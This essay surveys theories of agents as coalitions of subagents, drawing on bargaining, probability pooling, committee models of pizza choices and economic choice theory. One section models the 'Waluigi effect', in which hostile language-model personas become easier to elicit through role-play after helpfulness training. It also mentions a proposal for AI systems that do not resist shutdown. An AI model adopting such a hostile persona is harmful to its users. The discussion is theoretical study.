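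A coalition would also need something to hold its subagents to their agreements. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what could do this when nobody enforces them. He tentatively answers that an agent who breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so many agents may settle on keeping past commitments. He also concedes that bargaining over a random ballot rewards subagents for starting with extreme demands.

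Ngo's central hypothesis is that expected utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this system. The market's prices would then be the whole agent's beliefs, and the vote results would be its goals. In support, he cites work by Andrew Critch, which implies that merging agents who disagree about the future should bet their influence on it. If Alice thinks rain is 80 per cent likely, Bob thinks it is 40 per cent likely, and they start with equal weight, Alice should have twice Bob's weight after it rains. Ngo describes the rest of the theory as vague and tentative.

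Nearly all of this machinery protects against components that lie, bluff or break deals. A brain whose components are too simple to do these things would not need it. As another commenter pointed out, evolution also strongly favors cooperation among the systems inside one body, because they survive or die together, whereas members of a community can prosper at one another's expense. This difference is a reason to doubt that one theory fits every scale. *Notes on Compositional Agency* suggests another reason, conjecturing that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too little to share complex values, so the groups mostly pursue their own survival. A small family firm could have much richer goals.

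### Would the members merge?

Several readers of Ngo's proposal defended the standard theory. One argued that two agents would never settle for a merger if another were better for both of them. The mergers that meet this condition maximise some weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, with a coin toss to break ties. So agents who merge efficiently should become a single expected utility maximiser.

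Another reader thought Ngo had not taken Alice's preferences seriously. If she values cakes in proportion to their number, she should be willing to risk getting none for a good enough chance of getting many. Suppose she and Bob can spend 10 a day on cakes. On half the days a cake costs 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob, and on the other days the prices are reversed. If they split the money evenly, each gets 5 cakes on cheap days and 2.5 on expensive days, for an average of 3.75. If they spend everything on whoever's cakes are cheaper that day, each gets an average of 5.

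The example also depends on Alice valuing her tenth cake as much as her first. If value grows with the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights favour an even split, because √5 + √5 is about 4.5 while √10 + √0 is about 3.2. The unfairness in Ngo's example therefore comes as much from the unusual preferences he gave Alice and Bob as from Harsanyi's theorem.

Ngo accepted these points about ideal bargaining but thought such deals would quickly break down in practice. Each party would gain by lying about what its cakes cost, and a party that learned it would be the expensive one from then on would want to leave. It would also be efficient to make one party a dictator who gave both interests their proper weight, but neither would trust the other with that much power, which is also why countries tolerate the waste of democratic competition.

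This account is convincing for countries but much less so for a brain, because evolution and learning can change how a brain's components are connected without their consent. Since the components cannot refuse a merger, a constitution that protects them from one would serve no purpose.

Another objection was that an individual agent could choose to listen to others and do what a coalition of them would endorse. The woman at her desk can ask herself what her editor would say, or what she will think tomorrow, and let the answers settle what she does. She then acts as a coalition might, though her editor is not part of her mind. Ngo replied that this was like calling companies unnecessary because individuals could sign separate contracts with one another. Companies are a useful unit of analysis, and they have policies and internal politics that are hard to see by looking at one contract at a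 time. The objector agreed that companies are useful but would not define individuals as companies. For the theory of mind, the objector's argument is stronger, because we would expect a compromise between several points of view both from a coalition and from a single planner who can imagine those views.

### Chess engines and the man o' war

Cole Wyeth made a more systematic case against the theory in a discussion with Ngo. Wyeth was defending *AIXI*, which Ngo considers irrelevant to understanding realistic agents. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers have built rough approximations.

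Wyeth pointed out that if every agent consists of subagents, we can keep dividing agents forever. A theory that doesn't say where to stop may also fail to distinguish agents from other things. A lump of metal, for example, consists of molecules that cooperate in some sense, and the molecules consist of atoms.

Wyeth also offered counterexamples, such as a basic chess engine. It works through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies and so on, scores the resulting positions by a fixed formula, and chooses the move with the best worst case. It has a goal and a model of the game, and uses both to choose moves. If the opponent blocks one attack, it finds another, so within chess it is an agent even in the strong sense. Yet it contains no subagents, because the part that scores positions cannot plan and the part that lists moves has no goal.

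Ngo could reply that a chess engine never has to invent a concept, and that his theory is about agents that do. Wyeth answered this with an approximation of AIXI that learns a variety of games from scratch and, like the chess engine, has one model, one reward and no subagents. This shows that learning in unfamiliar surroundings doesn't automatically require subagents, but games are far simpler than the world, so a more capable agent might still need them.

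Ngo's positive argument is about robustness. Suppose someone can't find a mistake in a clever, convoluted plan, but they know from experience that plans like this go wrong. Ngo thinks a good agent must give weight to such a warning, even when it comes from a component that doesn't share the concepts used to make the plan. Fitting everything into one set of concepts would lose information, much as political factions that merge tend to ignore things that one of them cared about. An agent could do without such warnings only if it could calculate as far ahead as the best chess programs do, and even a superintelligence couldn't do that in the real world.

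This is a good reason for an agent to keep several incompatible models of the world but, as Wyeth observed, not a reason to make them compete. A doctor can consult a blood test and an X-ray that measure different things and sometimes point to different diagnoses, although neither test has goals.

One of Wyeth's examples is the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. One forms the float, while others sting, digest or reproduce, and none can survive alone. It is as much a coalition as any creature, but we predict it best by treating it as one animal that drifts and catches prey. Wyeth thinks close coalitions usually end up this way, because as their members come to serve a single purpose, they become parts of one agent rather than separate agents.

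*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes counting a group as a collective agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour. The colony would pass this test, but the test leaves open whether its members are still agents. The members of a man o' war look like poor candidates, because an organism that only digests has no view of the hunt. Wyeth also denied that ordinary bodies support Ngo's theory. Animals have many cells because a large cell could not exchange food and waste fast enough. Doubling a cell's width gives it four times the surface but eight times the volume to supply. A kidney also seems less like an agent than its cells do, which is awkward for Ngo's theory because it expects more agency at each higher level.

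Wyeth's evidence from machine learning is mixed. The best game-playing programs are not combinations of ten agents, as Wyeth says. Wyeth also said that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their components for each piece of text, don't seem worthwhile, but DeepSeek and other developers have built very strong language models this way. These models don't give Ngo's view much support, however, because an "expert" in them is a block of arithmetic that another component switches on, and it doesn't compete to be selected.

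### Where the division ends

Ngo agreed with Wyeth that the division into smaller agents has to stop. In his view it stops at subagents that work in domains, such as recognising shapes or picking up a cup, that are so simple that the subagents hardly ever need a new concept. A subagent for picking up a cup looks about a second ahead. It might assign a value of 1 to having the cup in hand by then, 0 to not having it, and −10 to knocking it over. Ngo said that with so little to plan, the difference between a planner and a rule of thumb is no longer well defined.

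Suppose the hand either grasps the cup or knocks it over, and the chance of knocking it over is *q*. Reaching is then worth (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 1 − 11*q*, so it is better than waiting as long as *q* is less than one in eleven. The cup subagent therefore needs only an estimate of the risk and a component that compares it with a fixed limit. That component is much like the number-picker in the program that compares mountains, which clearly contains no homunculus.

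Ngo's answer ends the regress but leaves most of the homunculus problem unsolved. The problem is worst near the top of his scheme, where he thinks many important subagents are so sophisticated that almost any description of one would also describe "a whole human". Such a subagent already has the abilities we wanted to explain, and the subagents that grasp cups are too low-level to explain them. Somewhere in between, components that cannot plan must form one that can. Markets, auctions and votes might be part of the explanation, but Ngo has not shown how subagents that grasp cups could give rise to one that plans a career.

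His answer also weakens the claim that agents are coalitions at every level. A cup subagent fails Ngo's test for a subagent, since it doesn't respond strategically to its place in the wider world. The simplest agents that pass must then consist entirely of components that fail. If one planner can be built from components that aren't agents, a whole person could be too. We would have to study brains to find out whether people are built that way, because we can't settle it with a general theory of agency.

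Ngo says the subagents have access to many of the same facts and memories and may share components, so he does not imagine them as separate little people. This overlap makes his theory more biologically plausible, but it also makes the subagents harder to distinguish from one planner with several goals, as with the sub-personalities of Minsky's Joan.

Wyeth later reported a partial change of mind. Bayesian agents such as AIXI start with a set of hypotheses and update their probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that this works assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Wyeth had come to doubt that an agent inside our universe could ever meet that assumption, since the agent is smaller than the world it is trying to model. Wyeth now regarded Bayesian updating as one good method among several for combining the advice of imperfect experts, but still wasn't convinced that coalitional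 agency was the right direction. The concession is about combining predictions, which doesn't require the experts to have goals. A forecaster can average five weather models, for example, without treating any of them as an agent.

### Coalitions of probabilities

Ngo has since helped to turn part of his programme into mathematics. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. Following active inference, they assume that an agent predicts the outcomes it favours, so a cat lover would give a high probability to stroking a cat. The welfare that agent *i* gets from an outcome *o* is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome:

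Wᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o)

They chose this measure because developers train language models to give high log-probability to real text. They form a coalition by *logarithmic pooling*, which raises each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. A member gains by joining if its average welfare is higher when outcomes follow the pool's probabilities than when they follow its own.

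Suppose two subagents both want the woman to write but disagree about what she should do if she takes a break. The table shows the result of pooling their probabilities with equal weights, alongside the ordinary average.

| | Write | Make tea | Go for a walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea subagent | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Walk subagent | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
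| Ordinary average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

By itself, the tea subagent has an expected score of 0.90 log 0.90 + 0.07 log 0.07 + 0.03 log 0.03, which is −0.386 with natural logarithms. Under the logarithmic pool, its score rises to −0.381. The walk subagent gains the same amount by symmetry, so both are better off in the coalition. Under the ordinary average, both scores would fall to −0.403.

Multiplying the members' probabilities can make both better off because it gives less probability than ordinary averaging does to outcomes they disagree about. Here, tea and walks lose probability to writing, which both members favour. Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off, and compare it to letting a randomly chosen member dictate the outcome.

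Logarithmic pooling has the same limitation if there are only two possible outcomes, because the pooled probability of each outcome then always lies between the members' probabilities. Suppose two subagents choosing between writing and browsing give writing probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The pooled probability is 0.82. The first subagent's score falls from −0.33 to −0.50, and the second's rises from −0.61 to −0.51. If they had favoured different outcomes, both scores would have fallen. With three or more outcomes, all the members can gain, as the tea and walk subagents do, but some sets of agents are so incompatible that no choice of weights benefits everyone.

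A coalition can benefit a subagent without benefiting all of that subagent's own members. The tea subagent, for example, could be an equal pool of two smaller subagents, one giving tea a probability of 60 per cent and the other less than 1 per cent. When the tea subagent joins the walk subagent, it gains, but the score of its tea-loving member falls from −0.73 to −1.09. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. This is a problem for a scale-free theory of stable coalitions, because a deal that suits the subagents may give their own members a reason to revolt.

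### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their mathematics to the Waluigi effect, a pattern that users have noticed in language models and named after the rival of the video game character Luigi. After developers train a model to be helpful, hostile responses can become easier to get, for instance through role-play. Lee and colleagues treat a model as a pool of personas and ask what happens when training gives a helpful persona, "Luigi", more weight.

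Suppose the helpful persona pushes the model's behaviour in one direction, a hostile persona pushes it equally hard in the other, and a neutral persona doesn't push at all. Training raises the helpful persona's weight by 0.10, but the model's overall behaviour can shift by at most 0.03. The hostile persona's weight must then rise by at least 0.07, at the expense of the neutral one. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result for small changes.

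The conclusion depends heavily on the limit. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour during fine-tuning, but they fine-tune it to change that behaviour. If they allowed a shift of 0.10, the hostile persona would not have to grow. It might not have to even under the tighter limit, since other helpful personas could lose weight instead.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, when only a small change is allowed, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad outputs more than strengthening the helpful one alone. This is a theorem about their model, not a test of a training method. They say that they have not matched personas to circuits in any real network, and that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are only convenient names for directions in the mathematics.

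### Is a distribution an agent?

A probability distribution lacks most of what we ordinarily expect of an agent. An agent's predictions can differ from its goals, as when a weather forecaster gives rain a 90 per cent probability but hopes for sunshine. In this theory, a single distribution serves as both prediction and goal, and it has no separate means of working out how to reach that goal.

The tea subagent doesn't even serve its own welfare very well. By Lee and colleagues' definition, its welfare would be −0.105 if the woman were certain to write, far better than the −0.381 it gets from the coalition. An agent that chose what was best for itself would therefore always write, but the tea subagent writes 90 per cent of the time because its distribution specifies that. Joining the pool benefits it mainly by making its behaviour more predictable.

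Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance is a logarithmic pool of as many different "subagents" as we like. For example, if one subagent gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, they pool with equal weights to exactly 0.5, which is a fair coin. So the coin is a coalition of a subagent that favors heads and one that favors tails, and it is equally a coalition of two that give heads 0.9 and 0.1.

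Requiring every member to gain excludes the coin, which has only two outcomes, but not a spinner. Suppose a board game's spinner has three sectors covering 90.8, 4.6 and 4.6 per cent of the circle. Its probabilities match those of the woman's coalition, so it too is a pool in which both members gain. Pooling two subagents with probabilities of about (0.887, 0.090, 0.023) and (0.887, 0.023, 0.090) gives the same result, and these subagents gain even more. Nothing about the spinner makes one division more correct than the other, and nobody would think it contains negotiators.

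The model also doesn't include bargaining. The weights are fixed, and no member changes its probabilities in response to what the others would do. The theorems therefore establish which combinations of preferences could benefit all their members if something had those preferences, but not whether anything does.

Ngo hopes to eventually find subagents inside neural networks by searching their weights and activity for the patterns of interaction that a finished theory would predict. One commenter expects today's networks to be too messy to have such a neat structure. The search would at least be a suitable method, because it would examine components and how they affect one another, not only the output probabilities.

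## Can behaviour alone show how many agents are inside?

We can divide a board game's spinner into a coalition of agents in many ways, and we can't tell from how it spins which division is correct. A person's choices might be more informative. Suppose an observer could watch someone choose from every combination of options but could not look inside their head. Could the observer work out how many agents had produced the choices?

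### Pizza by committee

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* suggests that some choices are evidence of a committee of subagents. In his example, an agent keeps whichever pizza it already has, refusing to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. This looks inconsistent but does the agent no obvious harm. If its preferences were circular, someone could charge it a penny for every swap until it had its original pizza back. Nobody can exploit this agent in that way, because it refuses both swaps.

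An agent's choices among three toppings can show that no single scale of value fits them. Suppose the agent always swaps mushroom for pepperoni, but never swaps anchovy for either of them, or either of them for anchovy. If refusing to swap in both directions meant equal value, anchovy would be worth the same as mushroom and the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then be worth the same, but the agent prefers pepperoni. Two toppings aren't enough to show this, because an agent that refuses to swap either for the other could value them equally.

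A committee of two would choose in exactly this way if each member could veto a swap. In a later essay, *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and David Lorell use themselves as the two members. The numbers below are one way to represent their preferences.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |

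John and David both gain from swapping mushroom for pepperoni, so they accept. John vetoes any swap of mushroom or pepperoni for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences among a finite number of options, as long as the preferences don't run in a circle. He extends the argument to choices that depend on the past. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. A committee can still represent these preferences if New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia count as separate options. Human choices depend heavily on what came before, so Wentworth proposes that people behave roughly like committees. He bets that a complete scan of a brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating.

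However, committees of different sizes can accept the same swaps. Suppose Mary joins John and David, and she prefers pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom. She would veto swapping pepperoni for anchovy, which John already vetoes, and anchovy for mushroom, which David already vetoes. Her arrival doesn't change which swaps the committee accepts, so an observer can't tell whether it has two members or three. The observer also can't rule out a single agent who has a list of acceptable swaps and has never worked out how anchovy compares with the rest.

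Giving each subagent a veto also matters more than simply having several subagents. When three subagents voted by majority on whether the woman at her desk should write, browse or sleep, their combined preferences formed a circle, although each subagent's own preferences were consistent. Vetoes rule out such circular choices, which a mind made of subagents could otherwise make. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that the rule for combining the subagents accounts for most of what such a model explains.

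The veto rule fits the woman's morning badly. She sits down to write and then opens a news site, which a writing subagent with a veto would have prevented. Committees with vetoes can explain why people stick with what they have, but temptation usually makes people switch. One defender suggested counting only the subagents that are strong enough to block a particular decision. This saves the theory, but we can't use it to predict anything unless we can tell beforehand which subagents are strong enough.

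Wentworth also offered a reason to expect real subagents behind the behaviour. If evolution rearranges a committee whose members have vetoes, the new committee will still avoid paying to go in circles, whereas most changes to other designs would remove this advantage. But a single agent with one scale of value also avoids circles, however evolution changes its values, so the argument doesn't favour several agents over one.

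### Would the committee strike a deal?

Four years later, Wentworth decided that his committee was throwing something away after all. Nate Soares had persuaded him in a conversation that Soares wrote up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth's original argument had ignored that the members can make agreements before anyone offers them a swap.

Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. Normally John vetoes the first swap and David the second. They could agree to give up both vetoes.

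| | What they end up with | Average value to John | Average value to David |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep their vetoes | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| They give them up | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |

Under the deal, the committee's two members have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom, a change they both like. The committee now ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. A single agent with one scale of value would make the same choices.

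The deal has to change if one offer is more common than the other. Suppose they start with anchovy three times as often as with mushroom. If both give up their vetoes, David loses anchovy too often, and his average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell propose that they draw lots when they sign. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of one in three, anchovy is again as likely as it was without a deal, and each gains 0.25 on average. If David keeps his veto, one scale of value can still represent the committee's choices, with pepperoni and anchovy equal and both above mushroom.

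Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee will keep making deals until it behaves like a single maximiser. They assume that John and David expect the same offers. Otherwise the two may not find odds that suit them both, though they could then bet with each other. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the pair think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If the pair thought ahead while trading, they might accept mushroom to exchange it for sausage later, and mushroom would lose value as time ran out. The contract would then have to specify a policy for each situation instead of one fixed ranking. Finally, the two must be able to make any contract they like, and their bargaining must not break down.

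The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the argument considers only one short-sighted way of choosing. (His proposal to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off had revived Wentworth's interest.) Suppose an agent has mushroom and knows that it can swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni, but can't go straight to pepperoni. The veto rule leaves it stuck with mushroom. An agent that looked ahead could reject any plan whose outcome is worse than that of another available plan. It would never keep the mushroom, because it could get pepperoni, which it prefers. But it could stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni without ever ranking those two. So an agent can avoid this loss without acquiring a complete set of preferences.

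Thornley's objection is a good answer to the claim that sensible agents must become single maximisers, but it doesn't help anyone count agents. If John and David make every deal that benefits both, they may end up maximising a weighted sum of their values, as in Harsanyi's theorem, so consistent choices are poor evidence that there is only one agent. Any gaps that remain in the preferences could mean that a committee failed to agree, or that there is only one agent. The gaps are even a little awkward for a theory of clever negotiators, since it has to explain why they missed a deal that would help them all. Wentworth and Lorell similarly ask economists why, if real markets don't behave like a single maximiser, as most economists say, nobody has got rich by arranging the missing contracts.

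### Two rankings for three options

Wentworth's committees can't make circular choices, but a model without vetoes can explain those too. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) asked how many rankings are needed to explain a person's choices if each menu, or set of available options, can have its own ranking. One ranking is enough only if a person who picks an option from a menu still picks it when some of the other options are removed.

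In a well-known example, a diner breaks this rule. He picks chicken when the restaurant offers chicken or steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain his choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without, but we needn't suppose that he contains two agents. He may always want the best meal, and think that a kitchen that serves frog's legs probably knows how to cook a steak.

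Kalai and his co-authors proved that for *n* options, *n* − 1 rankings are always enough. Suppose the woman can write, browse or sleep, and makes these choices:

| Available options | Her choice | Ranking that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Write, browse | Write | Sleep, write, browse |
| Browse, sleep | Browse | Browse, write, sleep |
| Write, sleep | Sleep | Sleep, write, browse |
| Write, browse, sleep | Browse | Browse, write, sleep |

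Her choices between pairs go in a circle, but two rankings explain all her choices. To find them, we start with an option she did not choose from the full menu, such as writing. For each other option, we make a ranking that puts that option first and writing second. If she browses or sleeps, the ranking with that option first explains it. She writes only when at least one other option is missing from the menu, and in the ranking that puts the missing option first, writing is the best of what remains. The same method works for any number of options.

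A theorist could call these rankings a sleeping subagent and a browsing subagent. On that account, she writes when she can't sleep because the sleeping subagent is in charge and writing is its second choice. The account fits her behaviour perfectly, but it is worthless as an explanation because it gives no reason why the sleeping subagent should be in charge at those times.

With three options, there are 24 possible patterns of choice. One ranking can explain 6 of them, and two rankings can explain all 24. With four options, there are 20,736 patterns. One ranking can explain only 24 of them, but three rankings can explain them all. So if a theorist may use *n* − 1 subagents for *n* options and put any of them in charge of any menu, no pattern of choice can count against the theory.

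When a few rankings explain all of someone's choices, that is more informative if there were many options. Kalai and colleagues also proved that, as the number of options *n* grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than *n* − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. If someone chose from all 1,013 menus containing at least two of ten dishes, and two rankings explained every choice, it would be very unlikely to be a coincidence.

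But the number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices would still not be a count of agents. If a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, explaining the guest's choices takes three rankings with 8 slices and ten with 1,000, even though the guest is only trying not to look greedy. If a voter always picks the middle candidate on a scale from left to right, explaining the voter's choices would take more than 40 rankings for 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed considerations, which the voter balances every time, would explain these choices better.

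The number can also be too low. Suppose someone looking for a flat takes the one with the shortest commute if any is within twenty minutes of work, and otherwise takes the cheapest. They use two criteria, but one ranking predicts all their choices: the flats within twenty minutes, ordered by commute, then the rest, ordered by price. An observer who saw only the choices would have no reason to suspect a second criterion.

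### Selves that share every decision

So far, one ranking has controlled each menu, but most theories of internal conflict suppose that several selves influence each decision. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) showed that even a complete theory of how the selves' preferences combine typically has no testable implications unless it also limits the number of selves. They measured how irrational a pattern of choices is by how often it breaks the rule that the diner broke. The number of violations that a theory is guaranteed to be able to explain rises in proportion to its number of selves. A theory with a small, fixed number of selves may therefore fail to explain the choices of someone who breaks the rule many times.

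An example with three options and two selves shows what such a limit rules out. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, give each preference a fixed weight and require that moving up in a self's ranking never stops an option from being chosen. Suppose one self has a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Whenever they disagree about a pair, the one with more weight wins, so choices between pairs follow its ranking and can't go in a circle. The woman's choices in the last table would refute this theory, although two rankings explained them easily when each could take sole charge.

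The two selves can still produce a compromise. In Green and Hojman's example, a person divides a dollar and can keep all of it, three quarters or half. A selfish self wants to keep the most and a fair-minded self the least. The person may take the larger share whenever there are only two options, but keep three quarters when all three are available. However, an option that loses to both of the others in pairs can never be chosen from all three. Two selves of this kind can produce at most 12 of the 24 possible patterns of choice, so a person's choices can contradict the theory. Two selves will not explain everyone, because experimenters have found people who make circular choices and people who choose the option that lost both pairs.

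de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, go further by treating the two selves as bargainers. Each self gives an option one point for every available option it considers worse. The person then chooses the option whose lower score is highest. Suppose that someone is choosing a flat, and one self cares about being near work while the other cares about good schools.

| Flat | Score from the work self | Score from the schools self | Lower score |
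|---|---|---|---|
| A (best schools, furthest from work) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B (in between on both) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (nearest to work, worst schools) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The person chooses B. Without C, the lower of each option's two scores would be 0, so A and B would tie. Adding C therefore helps B, even though the person doesn't choose C. Real shoppers often behave like this. Adding a slightly worse version of an option also draws them to that option, as the same rule predicts. de Clippel and Eliaz set out the conditions that choices must meet to fit the rule. They also show that when choices fit, an observer can largely recover the two rankings, but not which self has which.

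This is about as much as choices from menus could be expected to reveal, and it still doesn't show that there are two agents. A single flat-hunter who avoids any flat that does badly on either schools or distance would make the same choices. Isolated ants also change their preference between two nests when a decoy appears, and few people would say that an ant contains two negotiating agents.

### A part for every act

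In the online discussion of Internal Family Systems, someone said that phenomena contradicting the model would be very useful, but couldn't think what they would look like. PJ Eby answered that this was the problem, because if you can always postulate a part that wants to do whatever the person does, no behaviour can contradict the model. He thought that simpler models are more informative because they require you to specify the rules a person has learned and how they learned them.

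Kalai and his co-authors describe an explanation that deserves this criticism. If we make a separate ranking for every option, with that option at the top, we can explain any choice "retrospectively" by the ranking that favours it. For example, we can explain browsing by a browsing part and stopping by a stopping part. Eby is right that such parts explain nothing. But his criticism doesn't apply to every theory of subagents, because Green and Hojman's two selves cannot explain circular choices.

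It also applies to theories without parts. If Eby could invent a new learned reaction for every act, his model would be just as flexible. He avoids this only if he can say beforehand what triggers each reaction. Economists can likewise defend a single-agent model by redescribing the options. The polite guest has one consistent ranking if taking the largest slice and looking greedy counts as a different option from taking the same slice when a larger one is on the plate. This is reasonable if we know that the guest cares about manners. But if we add such details whenever a prediction fails, we can explain anyone as a single maximiser.

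Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about psychology in the same online community, prefers to describe a mind as one process of optimisation with inconsistent preferences. Worley compares it to a box of gears, each of them a preference. The gears sometimes turn smoothly together and sometimes grind, and their combined motion is what the person does. On this view, talking to a subagent is like wearing a mask that lets an actor express preferences the others usually drown out, without adding another actor. Worley accepts that subagents can lead to correct predictions and are easier to use than the full set of gears. They resemble the epicycles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits, which also gave good predictions without describing what was really there.

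Worley's description needs fewer agents, but it may need just as many preferences. Unless we know how the mechanism works, we can add a preference for browsing and another for stopping as easily as Eby's opponents can add parts. We could also label the woman's two rankings as preferences of a single process instead of two subagents without changing any predictions, so we can't tell from her choices which label is right. The main advantage of Worley's description is that a preference doesn't have to be able to plan, so the description avoids assuming abilities for which her choices give no evidence.

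### A small cast, chosen beforehand

A subagent theory rules out more behaviour if the theorist also specifies when each subagent takes charge. Kalai and his co-authors note that the explanation of the diner appeals to us partly because we can state simply when each ranking applies. Suppose a theorist says one subagent decides what the woman does when she can browse online, and another decides when she can't. If the full set of options is writing, browsing, sleeping and making tea, this theory allows at most 144 of the 20,736 possible patterns. The first subagent can rank the four options in 24 ways, and the second can rank the three that remain without browsing in 6 ways.

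The theorist can then watch some of her choices and predict others. Suppose she has no internet connection, and she writes when she could make tea and makes tea when she could sleep. The theory predicts that she will write when all three are available. If she makes tea instead, the theorist was wrong and may not add a tea-making subagent to explain the choice.

Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2020), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, apply this discipline to large datasets. Building on Ambrus and Rozen, they train a model on some menus and test it on others. The model combines several scoring functions, which stand in for selves, and their number limits how inconsistent its predictions can be. With only one function, the model must rank options the same way in every menu. They prove that six functions are enough to give each of two groups of menus its own ranking, and that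 eleven are enough for three groups. On choices of flights, hotels and news articles, the model predicted more accurately than the alternatives, though adding more functions helped less and less. This is good evidence that a model must allow some inconsistency to predict people's choices well, but a scoring function only assigns numbers to options and makes no plans.

A model that fixes the selves' goals in advance can also predict how they respond to one another. In *Allocation among multiple selves*, Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025) propose exactly three selves. An impulsive self, Hot, and a calmer one, Cold, want different things. The third, the Ego, divides the person's resources between them and cares only about how well those two do. Suppose Hot would spend 70 pounds on treats and 30 on necessities if it controlled all of 100 pounds, while Cold would do the reverse. The Ego gives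 each of them 50. Hot spends all 50 on treats because it can leave the necessities to Cold, and Cold likewise spends all 50 on necessities. Each self buys a more one-sided basket than it would have with all the money, and neither gets the overall result it likes best.

This prediction depends on each self anticipating what the other will buy, so it is more relevant to internal bargaining than a prediction about rankings. The Ego must also foresee how both selves will spend, so the model assumes planning rather than explaining it. If people did divide their spending this way, Liu and colleagues would have predicted something we might not expect from a single fixed ranking of baskets. But a single planner with separate budgets for treats and necessities could spend the money in exactly the same way.

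## How could one tell whether a component is an agent?

A single planner who keeps separate budgets can spend money in the same way as two selves who anticipate each other, so counting the agents behind a choice requires looking inside the chooser. But the parts of a brain or a neural network aren't labelled as agents, so researchers have to decide beforehand what they would need to find to call a part an agent.

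### Fitting the behaviour and finding the parts

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, the philosophers Kaplan and Craver (2011) hold that a model of the brain explains something, rather than merely redescribing it, only if the model plausibly maps onto the mechanism. Its variables must correspond to real components or to what those components do, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

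Kaplan and Craver discuss the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of how people coordinate their hands. If someone wags both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up, the fingers suddenly switch to mirroring each other. The model predicts this from a single variable, how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. But no variable in the model stands for a nerve or a muscle, so by Kaplan and Craver's standard it describes the switch without explaining it. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys that plays noughts and crosses, though nobody believes that its gears explain how people play.

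Some philosophers find the demand too strict. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, describes a model that she thinks explains without meeting it. She calls this a minimal model explanation, which explains why systems that differ in detail behave alike. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that we can explain an ability by the mathematical function a system computes, even if nobody knows how the brain computes it. Both may be right about explanation in general. But to say that the woman went online because two subagents made a deal is to make a claim about her components. If she has no such components, the claim is false, even if it accurately predicts what she does in the mornings.

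### Bargaining or adding up

The components of a mind can bargain only if they have different goals, so that an experimenter could in principle change one component's goal without changing the others'. Each component must also control something it can offer or withhold, and must adjust to what the others would do, including things they never actually do.

Most mechanisms that neuroscientists have proposed for choice only add up weights. The GPR model of the basal ganglia adds up saliences, and brain scans of people choosing between early and late rewards show a single value signal that would also be consistent with such a sum. Adding up weights can still produce a compromise, as the table shows for a writing component and a browsing component.

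| Option | Value to the writing component | Value to the browsing component | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write all morning | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Write until half past eleven, then browse | 8 | 3 | 11 | 24 |
| Write until eleven, then browse | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Browse all morning | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A circuit that adds the values will stop writing at eleven. So will two bargainers who follow a standard formula, due to the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies what each party gains compared with having no deal. (Here, both get nothing without a deal.)

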